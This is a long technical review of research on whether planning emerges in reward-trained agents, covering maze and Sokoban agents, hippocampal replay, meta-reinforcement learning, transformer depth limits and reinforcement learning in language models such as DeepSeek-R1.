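Two rollouts earn the agent an extra reward, while ten leave it worse off than if it had never stopped to think.

A rollout takes 120 milliseconds, which is 0.3 of the time for a move, so it is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average. If a wrong turn wastes two moves, one to make it and one to undo it, then even a rollout that always prevented the error would be worthwhile only if the agent had more than a 15% chance of going wrong. The chance is usually much lower for an agent next to the goal, but may be much higher for one that has just landed in an unfamiliar part of the maze. Consistent with this, the trained agents performed more rollouts early in each return and far from the goal.

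The value of thinking also depends on how good the agent's immediate reactions are. Smaller networks often performed more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size performed fewer as training went on. Labiosa and Hanna (2026) found a similar shift in *When to Plan*. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses between a fast reactive network and a slower, supplied planner, given a measure of the reactive network's uncertainty. Agents using this policy reached goals sooner than agents that always reacted or always planned. As the reactive network improved by copying the planner, the policy came to rely on that network completely. Training can therefore also teach an agent to stop planning, if it meets similar situations often enough to learn good reactions to them.

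### Thinking times in people and replay in rats

Jensen and colleagues gave the same maze task to people online and analysed the results of 94 of them. They estimated how long each person thought before each move by allowing for the time the same person needed when the screen showed the best route. Like the agents, people thought longer before the first move of each return to the goal and when they were further from it.

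The match was much weaker for individual decisions. When the researchers made the agent follow each person's path, the correlation between its probability of performing a rollout and the person's thinking time was 0.186. Distance to the goal alone predicted thinking time better, with a correlation of 0.272. Among moves at the same distance from the goal, the correlation between agent and person fell to 0.070, which is more than chance would produce but accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in thinking times. Any agent that thinks more when it is farther from the goal would reproduce the main pattern.

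The comparison with rats concerns *hippocampal replay*. Some cells in the hippocampus are active when a rat is in a particular place. While the rat rests, these cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from three rats that had to keep returning to a "home" location in a maze whose walls changed between sessions.

The replayed paths crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home location more often. If a replay reached home without crossing a wall, its first step matched the rat's next step 62% of the time, compared with 40% for other replays. The difference disappeared on trips to a random location the rat didn't know in advance. The agent's rollouts showed similar patterns.

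The researchers could show that rollouts changed the agent's behaviour, but a rat's replay might have either changed what the animal did next or merely reflected an existing inclination to go home. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers looked at series of at least three replays during a single rest. Later replays were more likely to reach home, as expected if each one improved the plan. But the same trend would appear if rats tended to stop after a successful replay, because a series of three would then usually begin with failures. The researchers could rule out this explanation for the agent but not for the rats.

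Part of the resemblance was also built in, because Jensen and colleagues made rollouts follow paths through the maze and occur only while the agent stood still, which are two well-known features of replay.

### Learning which future to examine

The agent in these mazes can choose whether to simulate a route, but not which one, because every rollout follows its current policy. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, by Sixing Chen and colleagues, removes this restriction. Their recurrent network can send queries to a separate module, which they call an information generator, and it receives each answer as part of its next input. Training maximises the rewards from the network's actions minus a small penalty for each query.

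In the main planning task, the network has to find a good path through a branching tree of 11 states. Each state is worth between −8 and +8 points, and both the tree and the points change on every trial. Each question about a state subtracts 0.24 points and reveals the state's value, the state before it and the states it leads to. To do well, the network has to weigh this penalty against what it might learn.

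For example, suppose the network has to choose between two final states. The first is known to be worth +2, but the second could have any of eight values: −8, −4, −2, −1, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Querying the second state changes the best choice only if its value is 4 or 8, so the average gain is (2 + 6)/8 = 1 point, well above the query penalty of 0.24. If the first state were worth +8, no result could improve the choice, and the network should act without querying.

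The trained network first queried states on promising paths. If one branch had earned 4 points so far and another had lost 8, it tended to explore the first. This is called *best-first search*, and the network followed it more closely when each query carried a larger penalty. The network also queried states it had already examined, which is unnecessary in a textbook version with perfect memory.

The network also had to learn how to use the answers. A high value further along a path made the network more likely to choose the earlier state that led there. But a low value did not make it less likely to choose that earlier state, even when both of the states that followed were bad. This shortcut is more optimistic than the textbook calculation, although it made little difference to the network's behaviour.

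More of the planning is learned here than in the maze agent, because the module only describes one state at a time and the network learned to choose the order of its queries and combine the results. The researchers still imposed some structure. The network had to finish its queries before it acted, and it couldn't query a state until it had queried the one before it, so it could only search forwards from the start.

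People who did this task could see a state's value only while looking at it, so the researchers could compare participants' eye movements with the network's queries. Both people and the network concentrated on states near the start and on promising paths, but only people often looked back at the previous state, perhaps because they were backtracking.

### Matches with brain activity

Chen and colleagues also compared their networks with brain recordings. When macaques choose between two pictures that predict different rewards, activity in their orbitofrontal cortex alternates between the values of the two options. The networks' internal activity also alternated as they sampled one option and then the other. In both macaques and networks, the value of the option they eventually chose appeared more often.

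Another comparison used magnetic recordings of brain activity in people who had learned a loop of nine objects. To judge an offer, they had to work out which objects would come next and add up the points. When people started one object earlier, a similar sequence of brain activity appeared later, which suggests they were stepping through the objects in their minds. The network queried the next object in the loop 97% of the time, and its activity shifted in the same way.

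The researchers had set up the training to encourage some of these results. They penalised sampling by different amounts in different tasks, partly to reproduce how quickly the macaques alternated. In the task with nine objects, they also penalised the network early in training for querying objects off the correct path. They withheld the scoring rules so that the network couldn't memorise which offers to accept. The network learned from reward to simulate, but with a good deal of help, which makes its match with the brain data less surprising.

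Even a close match with brain activity can't establish which mechanism an artificial network has learned, because different mechanisms can produce the same activity. For example, recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys show that separate groups of neurons represent several steps of a planned sequence at the same time. Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, reproduced this with a model that infers a whole sequence of actions from its goals and what it senses. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, explain similar recordings with a network in which neurons for compatible steps excite each other until the activity settles into a complete path. In the 2024 model, by contrast, the agent imagines one step after another. The brain might use more than one of these methods, and Jensen,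 Doohan and colleagues suggest that step-by-step search is more useful in unfamiliar environments.

### Where the simulator comes from

The maze agent and Chen and colleagues' network are good evidence that reward across many tasks can teach a network to control its own planning. Neither experiment tested whether reward can also produce the simulator, because the maze agent's world model had its own training signal and Chen and colleagues supplied their network's simulator as a fixed module.

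The 2026 study by Jensen, Doohan and colleagues comes closer to such a test. They trained ordinary recurrent networks on a task in which the reward in each location changes at every step. The networks received information about these rewards in advance and had to choose a path that collected as many as possible. They had no separate world model and were not trained to predict future states.

The networks nevertheless learned to represent their whole future path before they moved. In effect, their weights stored which locations can follow which. The connections between the groups of neurons for successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the connections between locations, compared with 0.72 for other environments of the same kind. When the researchers strongly stimulated the representation of one location on a slightly worse path, the network's plan switched to that entire path.

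In another version, the walls changed on every trial. The networks learned connections for moves that were possible in at least some mazes, and information about a wall suppressed the neurons for moves through it. The same fixed weights could therefore provide a different world model for each maze, much as an agent trained across many tasks would need.

But like Fang and Rajan's transformer, these networks learned from examples of the best action at each step, not from reward. None of these experiments tested whether an agent that has to find good paths by trial and error would form the same connections.

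## What emergence depends on: tasks, memory, computation and built-in structure

Whether an agent learns to plan through trial and error probably depends on how varied its tasks are, how much it can remember, how much it can compute before each action, and what its designers built into it. Researchers have varied all four, but most measured only how well their agents adapted to new tasks. An agent can adapt without planning, by identifying the task and following stored rules, so most of these results are only indirect evidence about planning.

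### How many tasks it takes to stop a network memorising

The clearest measurements come from networks that learn to predict, because experimenters can generate as many prediction tasks as they like. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they applied one random transformation to every image and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might be labelled 7. The network saw a series of labelled images and had to label the next one.

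A transformer trained on few tasks memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples it was given. With more training tasks, it used the examples to recognise which training task it faced, but it couldn't learn a new one. It started to learn new tasks from examples only when there were at least 8,192 training tasks and the network was large enough. After 99 examples, a transformer trained on scrambled digits labelled 74% of digits correctly in new tasks. It also labelled 62% of clothing images correctly, although it had never trained on clothing. Guessing would get about 10% right.

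*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found a similar change in a simpler problem. Each task had eight hidden weights, and the network had to predict an output from up to 15 noisy examples of inputs and outputs. A network can do this well in two ways. It can store the hidden weights from every training task and average them according to how well they fit the examples, which is ideal for the training tasks, or it can use a general formula that works for any weights.

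The change came between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. More examples of the same tasks moved the network towards the stored weights below that range and towards the general formula above it. A developer who adds data but no new tasks may therefore reinforce memorising.

Above the threshold, the network did slightly worse on its training tasks than the ideal predictor for those tasks, but much better than that predictor on new ones. It generalised because it fell short of the ideal, which complicates the theory that training on many tasks produces an ideal Bayesian agent for those tasks.

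The threshold varies with the tasks, the network and the training method. It rose when Raventós and colleagues used more hidden weights per task or a larger network, and it fell sharply when they penalised large weights in the network. A network with half as many layers, each half as wide, switched from memorising to a general method at about 2,900 tasks. Larger networks have more room to memorise, so they may need more tasks before a general method is the easier solution.

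Both networks learned to learn, but neither study involved actions, so the networks' general methods only had to extract a pattern from examples, not predict what an action would lead to.

### Adaptive Agent and its 25 billion tasks

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, scaled up meta-RL at DeepMind. Their agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. A task combines a landscape, a goal, and rules for what happens when certain objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent keeps its memory from one attempt to the next.

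After 100 billion training steps, AdA improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the players reported lag. One task that people could solve but AdA couldn't required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in its training world.

Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks. The complexity of the tasks also mattered, because larger networks had less of an advantage in a simpler world.

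The agents also needed suitable tasks at the right time. Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to learn much from. The researchers tried two ways of selecting tasks:

- comparing the agent's score with that of a policy that does nothing, and using the task only if the two scores met certain conditions;
- keeping an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and returning to them often.

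Both methods worked much better than choosing tasks at random, and the archive worked best. With both, the chosen tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although neither method selected for complexity.

Even with well-chosen tasks, a large network had trouble getting started. A transformer with 265 million parameters (weights) did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. The researchers then used distillation, in which the large network spent its first four billion steps also learning to match the choices of a smaller agent they had already trained. With this help, the large network overtook the small one. Kirsch and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their classifiers, which could train for about 35,000 steps with hardly any progress. Using the same label order in a fraction of each batch gave the network something easy to memorise first and removed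 the delay.

AdA is impressive evidence of adaptation, but Bauer and colleagues didn't test whether it plans. AdA typically tried combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. An agent could do this with a record of what it had tried and a few learned rules. AdA's training algorithm also included a component that predicted rewards, values and the agent's own actions up to four steps ahead, or about half a second, so AdA wasn't model-free. If researchers found planning in AdA, they would have to work out how much of it came from this component.

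### Memory that training gives the agent a reason to use

An agent that has to learn the rules of its world needs memory to store them. Kirsch and colleagues compared several kinds of network and found that the amount of information a network could carry forward was a much better predictor of how well it learned new tasks than its number of parameters. A recurrent network with 256 units carries forward 256 numbers, while a four-layer transformer that keeps 256 numbers per layer for each of 100 earlier inputs can draw on 102,400. In their experiments with digits, a recurrent network reached 25% accuracy after 99 examples and a transformer reached 74%.

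AdA showed the same pattern. The agent failed to adapt when it used an ordinary recurrent network. Giving that network access to 64 stored past states recovered most of the transformer's performance. Transformers with longer memories scored better, even when the shorter memories were in principle long enough to cover all the attempts.

Lengthening the agents' memory helped only if their training episodes were also made long enough to require it. Agents trained with up to six attempts per task stopped improving after 13 attempts. Agents with longer memories, trained with up to 24 attempts, kept improving for more than half an hour.

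Long memories take a lot of computation in a transformer, because it compares each step with every earlier one. Extending the memory from 5 attempts of 300 steps each to 48 makes it 9.6 times as long but requires about 92 times as many comparisons. Hoppmann and Scholz cite the computation needed to train models like AdA as a reason to develop transformers that process experience in stages. *METTA* (2026) takes a related approach, handling adaptation within an episode separately from the evidence gathered over many episodes. This improved adaptation in simulated walking, object handling and navigation, and the agents also adapted to families of tasks absent from training.

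An agent in an unfamiliar maze has to remember the layout, and it may also need memory to store a half-finished plan, as the Sokoban network does between moves. A test of adaptation can't distinguish these two uses. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to show the agent the whole maze, so that it has nothing to discover, and then check whether removing its memory still makes its routes worse.

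### Larger and more varied training since 2025

AdA generated its own experience, which is slow and expensive, so more recent projects often train on recorded experience instead. *Vintix II* (2026) trained on more than 700 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in 10 domains and held back 46 other tasks for testing. It builds on Lee and colleagues' method of predicting the best action. It did substantially better on new tasks than a 2025 system that had learned to imitate the progress of a reinforcement learning algorithm. That earlier system did well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones.

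The 209 tasks that were enough here and the 8,192 that the digit classifiers needed aren't directly comparable, because the counts depend on what a researcher calls a task. Two scrambled sets of digits have no images in common but the same structure, while one robotics task may include many goals and starting positions. Emergence probably depends on how hard it is to do well with stored responses, which the number of tasks doesn't measure.

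Another approach is to generate training environments at random. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes a system called OmniRL, whose training tasks have randomly generated rewards and action effects. Such tasks should make it hard to rely on familiar layouts, since the agent has to find out what its actions do. They seem well suited to producing a world model in the inner loop, though good performance wouldn't show that the agent had one. *ICR-RL* also presents its own method, which lets an agent learn in context without training on any reinforcement learning tasks. It estimates values for a new task using a general network for predicting numbers from examples.

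*Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) addresses world models more directly, by studying networks that learn to predict a new environment from a record of experience in it. The networks trained on up to 32,000 generated mazes, and on variants of a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. For the pole task, the researchers kept the total training data at 25.6 million steps to separate the effect of variety from that of more data. Both the variety of environments and the length of the record matter. However, the networks were trained specifically to predict, so the results don't show that an agent would learn to predict in order to collect reward.

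### Why planning takes steps in sequence

More tasks and more memory don't help an agent that has too little time to work out a plan. An agent can consider many routes at once, but it normally has to work through the moves in each route in order, because the result of each move depends on where the one before it led.

Suppose each update of a network passes information only from a square to its neighbours, and the goal is 20 squares away. Information about the goal takes 20 updates to reach the agent's square. If the network also works outwards from the agent, the two halves of the route meet after 10 updates. The main Sokoban network has three layers and three ticks, so it makes nine updates per action:

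| Direction of search | Updates needed for 20 squares | Actions before the route is complete |
|---|---|---|
| From one end | 20 | 3 |
| From both ends | 10 | 2 |

The network can complete the route only because its memory keeps the unfinished route between actions. Without memory, it would have to start again before each action and would find the route only once the agent had wandered close enough to the goal.

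Any connection between distant squares weakens this limit. In the Sokoban network, for example, each square also receives a summary of the whole board. This summary might indicate at once that the goal is in the east, although it probably has too little room for every detail of a route. A transformer's attention can connect any two locations directly, which allows a much faster method. The network first records which pairs of squares are one step apart. If A leads to B and B leads to C, it can then record that A leads to C in two steps. Combining these longer links in the same way covers 4 steps, then 8, 16 and 32, so a 20-square route takes five rounds of combining instead of 20 updates. However, the network has to keep track of pairs of squares, and a maze with 225 squares has 50,625 ordered pairs.

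### What a network of fixed depth can work out

Complexity theorists study how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. One problem close to planning is *graph connectivity*, which involves deciding whether any route leads from one point in a network to another. An agent that can reliably find routes can also solve this problem.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains that, under common conjectures, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve graph connectivity for graphs of every size. But the number of layers doesn't have to grow very fast. The paper proves that for any number of layers d, some transformer with d layers can solve the problem for every graph with up to

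2^((d − 20)/2)

points. With 36 layers, that is 256 points, enough for a maze of 15 × 15 squares. With 40 layers, it is 1,024, enough for a maze of 30 × 30. Four more layers are therefore enough for a maze with four times as many squares. The formula gives a size that is certain to be enough, and much smaller networks might manage the same mazes.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about transformers with a limited number of layers that have to answer without writing out intermediate steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that the limit probably applies even when there are no choices to make. For example, a network might be given the squares of two separate one-way corridors in jumbled order, along with a starting square, and have to find where that square's corridor ends. If another standard conjecture is true, a fixed number of layers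 isn't enough to do this for corridors of every length.

*On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) points out that "constant depth" describes how depth changes as the input grows. An image network with 152 layers has constant depth because it uses 152 layers for every image. The theorems don't prove that such a network fails on any particular maze, and an agent that only sees small boards may never reach the limit. They also apply only to a single pass through the network, so an agent that keeps intermediate results in memory over several steps can get past the limit.

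A network deep enough to solve graph connectivity in general still has to learn the method, and training may instead produce a shortcut that works for the training graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites experiments in which connectivity became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew. According to the paper's full title, they learn the general method "only with the right data".

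Researchers have rarely varied computation by itself in agents that learn from reward. AdA's scores rose as its transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, especially when the agent had more attempts, but a larger network can store more as well as compute more. Guez and colleagues' comparisons of layers and ticks in Sokoban don't isolate computation either. The best evidence still comes from giving a trained Sokoban agent extra thinking time, which changes neither its weights nor what it can see.

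### The dispute over built-in planners

If planning needs a suitable computation, engineers could write it instead of relying on training to find it. Sharkey's 2023 post for Conjecture, which set out four conditions for inner learning, prompted a disagreement about this. One commenter had a hunch that very capable agents would need a planning component written by people, and that without one, an agent might learn a little planning but not enough to be seriously dangerous. The commenter accepted that model-free training could in principle produce powerful planners, since evolution had produced humans.

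The person who replied leaned instead towards learned planning, because a learned procedure could turn out to be much better than a hand-written one. They cited the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. They also suggested a middle possibility, in which designers give an agent a structure that favours planning but doesn't force it, and the agent still learns to plan.

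The Sokoban network, with its board-shaped memory, fits this middle possibility well. It also outplayed several networks with more explicit structures for planning, so a built-in planner isn't always an advantage. But we can't tell from one successful design in one game how much of its structure was necessary, and Bush and colleagues leave the roles of the network's design and the environment to future work.

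Built-in structure can also make learning harder, even when it suits the final solution. Beck (2025), in *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that ignore the order of past events. Such networks can represent the best policy because, in principle, order shouldn't matter for identifying a task, just as the order of coin tosses doesn't matter for estimating a coin's bias. But networks learned more robustly with some sensitivity to order, because they could then represent imperfect policies that helped them reach the best one.

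### Adding a search to an agent that learns in context

One way to investigate the dispute is to give an agent explicit help with planning and see how much it improves. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, Son, Lee and Kim (2025) started with a transformer that imitates how other agents learn. They recorded ordinary reinforcement learning agents learning many tasks and trained the transformer to predict the next action in these records. On a new task, the transformer improves much as those agents did, without changes to its weights. It also copies their inefficiency, such as repeating poor actions for a while after finding better ones.

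The researchers also trained the transformer to predict the next observation, the next reward and the total future reward for a given action. They added a programmed search that used these predictions at decision time. In one set of tasks, the agent looked for a hidden goal on a 9 × 9 grid and could see only its own position. Before each move, the search kept the ten most promising imagined sequences of actions and extended each by all five possible actions.

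The agents with this search learned faster and performed better. An agent that learned to make the same predictions but didn't use them to search performed about as well as agents that had never learned to predict. The world model was therefore of little use until someone added a procedure for using it, which is direct evidence that having a model is different from planning with it. However, the policy was trained to imitate, which didn't encourage it to use the predictions. A policy trained to maximise reward might have learned to use them.

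On five robot-arm tasks, the search raised one agent's average success rate from 92% to 97% and another's from 82% to 84%. The agent sampled ten possible actions, predicted the total future reward for each, and took the best. It evaluated consequences before acting, but compared only single actions, not sequences of them. Increasing the search size beyond ten gave little further benefit in the two tasks where Son and colleagues varied it.

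The quality of the recorded experience had a much larger effect. When the researchers used records from a different learning algorithm, which they hadn't tuned for these tasks, the better agent's average fell to 34% without the search and 36% with it. A longer record of the current task also made the transformer's predictions more accurate. This is unusually clear evidence that memory improves a world model as well as performance.

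### Giving an agent the results of planning

*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) gives its agent the results of a planning calculation instead of a search procedure. The agent is an updated version of Duan and colleagues' RL² with a transformer as its memory. While the agent explores a new task, a separate program keeps a table of what each action has led to. The program uses this table to calculate the value of every action, then passes the agent the values for the current state and the number of times the agent has tried each action there.

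The calculation, called *value iteration*, works backwards from rewards. In the first round, a reward at the goal raises the value of the squares next to it, in the second round the value of their neighbours, and so on. A goal 12 steps away so affects the values of the agent's current options only after 12 rounds. The agent can ignore the values, and early in a task it often should, because they are based on very little experience.

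| Task | Score of RL² | Score of RL³ |
|---|---|---|
| Five slot machines, 500 steps | 392 | 393 |
| Random environments with 10 states, 500 steps | 928 | 927 |
| The same agents, given 1,000 steps without retraining | 1,872 | 1,917 |
| 11 × 11 grid with obstacles and hazards | 524 | 630 |
| 13 × 13 grid with obstacles and hazards | 584 | 902 |
| 13 × 13 grid with more predictable moves than in training | 960 | 1,574 |

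The values made the most difference on large grids and none where the agent didn't need to think far ahead. The ordinary agent evidently hadn't learned an equally good way to work out a route from its experience of a grid. This supports the commenter's view, at least for agents of this size with this much training.

The extra program supplies a world model, a planning method and many sequential rounds of computation. It also compresses any amount of experience into a few values, so the agent has to store less in memory. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test these contributions separately, so it is hard to say which of them the ordinary agent lacked. They showed, however, that the values can be quite rough. When they merged neighbouring squares into pairs for the calculation, the agent kept 92% of its score on the standard 13 × 13 grid, while the additional computing time fell from about 100%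 to 10%.

### Collecting the experience that a model needs

An agent with a built-in world model still has to visit enough of the world to make it accurate. A reward for reaching one goal may give it little reason to do so. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, a study from November 2026, compared 24 ways of rewarding an agent for exploring when it has no task. These fall into three families:

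- *curiosity*, which rewards the agent when its predictions are wrong or uncertain;
- *entropy*, which rewards it for visiting states it has rarely visited;
- *competency*, which rewards it for being able to bring about clearly different outcomes.

All the agents used Dreamer, a system with a built-in world model that trains its policies on imagined experience. After the agents had explored, the researchers used each agent's model to train a policy for a real task, then measured how well the policy did before any practice outside the model. Curiosity gave the best results overall, particularly with models that learned to reconstruct what the agent saw. In simulated body control, many methods matched an agent that had trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a version of the Crafter game, the best method reached 51% of such an agent's performance.

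Taxi networks trained only on efficient routes developed poor maps. Curiosity addresses the same weakness by sending the agent where its model is still unreliable. However, Keller and colleagues' agents had a component trained only to predict, so the study shows what kind of experience improves a world model but not whether reward alone would create one. Intrinsic rewards might also lead a model-free agent to learn about its surroundings, but the study didn't test any model-free agents.

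In Craftax, additional policy training inside the world model improved the agent's first attempts at the task but made it worse at learning from real experience afterwards. Keller and colleagues see this as a mismatch between getting the most out of a fixed model and adapting to new experience.

### When more planning makes an agent worse

A similar problem can occur at decision time. A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result, and a prediction may be good only because the model is wrong. The more plans the agent considers, the more likely it is to find such an error. Suppose an agent knows a safe plan worth 5 points and also considers unfamiliar plans that are worth nothing. For each unfamiliar plan, there is a 1% chance that the model wrongly predicts 10 points. If the agent considers 10 such plans, it has about a 10% chance of choosing a worthless one, and its average score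 is 4.5. If it considers 100, the chance rises to 63% and the average falls to 1.8.

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, reports a small experiment in which a simulated pusher had to move a block into position. The agent used a learned world model and a small network that improved a plan over several rounds. Chen repeated the same decision with 4, 8 or 12 rounds and left everything else unchanged. The agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. In both cases where extra rounds turned a success into a failure, the model had predicted that the plan from the extra rounds would end closer to the goal.

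Only two outcomes worsened, both in the same scene, so this shows that more planning can hurt but not how often. Chen couldn't determine whether the cause was errors in the model or another part of the system, such as how it measured distance to the goal.

In another of Chen's comparisons, an existing learned planner called LePlanner succeeded on all 16 scenes and needed under 6 seconds of planning in total. Two standard hand-written search methods using the same world model succeeded on 2 and 7 scenes, and needed 49 and 218 seconds. LePlanner might have been trained on these scenes, and Chen gave the hand-written methods a fairly small search budget. Still, training can evidently produce a planning procedure that is faster and more reliable than a hand-written one, even if people first have to decide to build a planner, as they did with LePlanner.

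The two sides may therefore be right about different things. In these experiments, agents usually benefited when people supplied a model and a way to use it, but training sometimes worked out the details better than people did. None of the experiments was large enough to test the commenter's prediction about very capable agents.

### The evidence for each requirement

The table lists the best evidence for each candidate requirement. In most cases, the evidence shows only that the candidate helps, not that agents need it.

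| Candidate requirement | Best evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied tasks | Networks stopped memorising above about 8,000 tasks (Kirsch and colleagues) or 16,000 to 33,000 (Raventós and colleagues) | Adaptation |
| Tasks of suitable difficulty | AdA did much better with selected tasks than with random ones (Bauer and colleagues) | Adaptation |
| Enough memory | State size predicted learning better than parameter count did (Kirsch and colleagues) | Adaptation |
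| A long record of the current task | Longer records gave more accurate predictions (Son and colleagues) | World models |
| Informative experience | Curiosity built the most useful models overall (Keller and colleagues) | World models |
| Computation in sequence | Thinking time helped trained Sokoban agents, and theory limits networks of fixed depth (*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*) | Planning |
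| A network structure that suits the task | DRC learned to plan in Sokoban, but nobody has isolated the effect of its structure | Planning |
| A procedure for using the model | Learned predictions helped only when a programmed search used them (Son and colleagues) | Planning |

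## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Large language models now combine most of the conditions that the experiments above varied separately. Their developers reward them for solving huge numbers of different problems in mathematics, programming and tool use. A long *context*, the text a model can read while it works, serves as memory. The model can also write thousands of words before it acts, which allows far more sequential computation than one pass through the network. When such a model plays a game it has never seen, its weights usually stay fixed, so it can only store what it learns in its context or in files it writes.

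Language models are a poor test of whether planning can emerge from reward, because reward comes late in their training. They first go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human text. That text describes what happens when someone drops a glass or sacrifices a queen in chess, and it includes proofs with abandoned attempts, video game walkthroughs, and the games' source code. A language model that plans after reinforcement learning may therefore have been able to plan already, unlike the Sokoban network, which started from random weights and so must have learned to plan while playing Sokoban. The best available check is to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

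### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from a study of rhyming, which did not involve rewards for reaching goals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and traced the model's internal activity as it wrote the second. Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

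They then suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this no longer rhymed. In a larger test on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time. The chosen word therefore affects the words that come before it, much as inserting an arrow into the Sokoban network changes the agent's route.

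This meets two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions, since the model represents a future output and the representation guides what it writes. The evidence for the third condition, evaluation, is weaker. Two candidates were active together, but the experiment didn't show that the model predicted how each line would turn out and chose on that basis. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after pretraining, so the result can't show what pretraining does alone.

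An earlier study, *Future Lens* (2023), predicted later words in GPT-J's output from the network's internal state at a single word, with up to about 48% accuracy. GPT-J was not trained with reinforcement learning, so some anticipation comes from learning to predict text. Much of it could be shallow, because a model that has started a stock phrase can finish it without planning.

### What reward added in DeepSeek-R1

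*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. The company trained a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by rewarding it for correct final answers, which a program could check, and for following a required format. It gave this version, called R1-Zero, no worked solutions to imitate. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

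Its responses also grew from hundreds of words to thousands. The model increasingly rechecked its steps, noticed mistakes and tried other approaches, and in one widely quoted case it broke off to note an "aha moment". The reward didn't directly target any of this, but rechecking a solution raised the chance of a correct answer, so training reinforced it, just as the outer loop in the maze favours a memory for the route.

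*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already corrected itself at times before any reinforcement learning. The paper also traced part of the growth in response length to the training algorithm, which penalised long wrong answers less than short ones. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always mean more searching.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tested how a model's behavior before reinforcement learning affects how much it improves. Two pretrained models of similar size, from the Qwen and Llama families, received the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and backtrack from dead ends, which Llama rarely did. When the researchers first trained Llama on a few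 examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked nearly as well if they showed the habits. Backtracking is close to search, and in this experiment reward could strengthen it only in a model that already did it fairly often.

### Creating an ability or making it more frequent

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever gives language models abilities they lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

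Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100, the chance of solving a given problem at least once in 100 attempts, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem on 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 30%, while its pass@100 has fallen to 50%.

The researchers found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had many. A model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, which favours the model with more varied answers. However, the researchers read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning.

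*ProRL* (2025) gives the strongest evidence on the other side. It trained a small model for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, so earlier studies may have stopped too soon or trained on problems the models could already partly solve.

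Both results can be true, and the distinction between them is partly one of degree. A model that would find a ten-step solution once in a billion attempts can already solve the problem only in the sense that a typist hitting random keys can write any novel. Most of what reinforcement learning does in any agent is raise such small probabilities until a skill becomes reliable. But the question of emergence also depends on how much ability the model has before reinforcement learning begins, and in mathematics it already has a lot.

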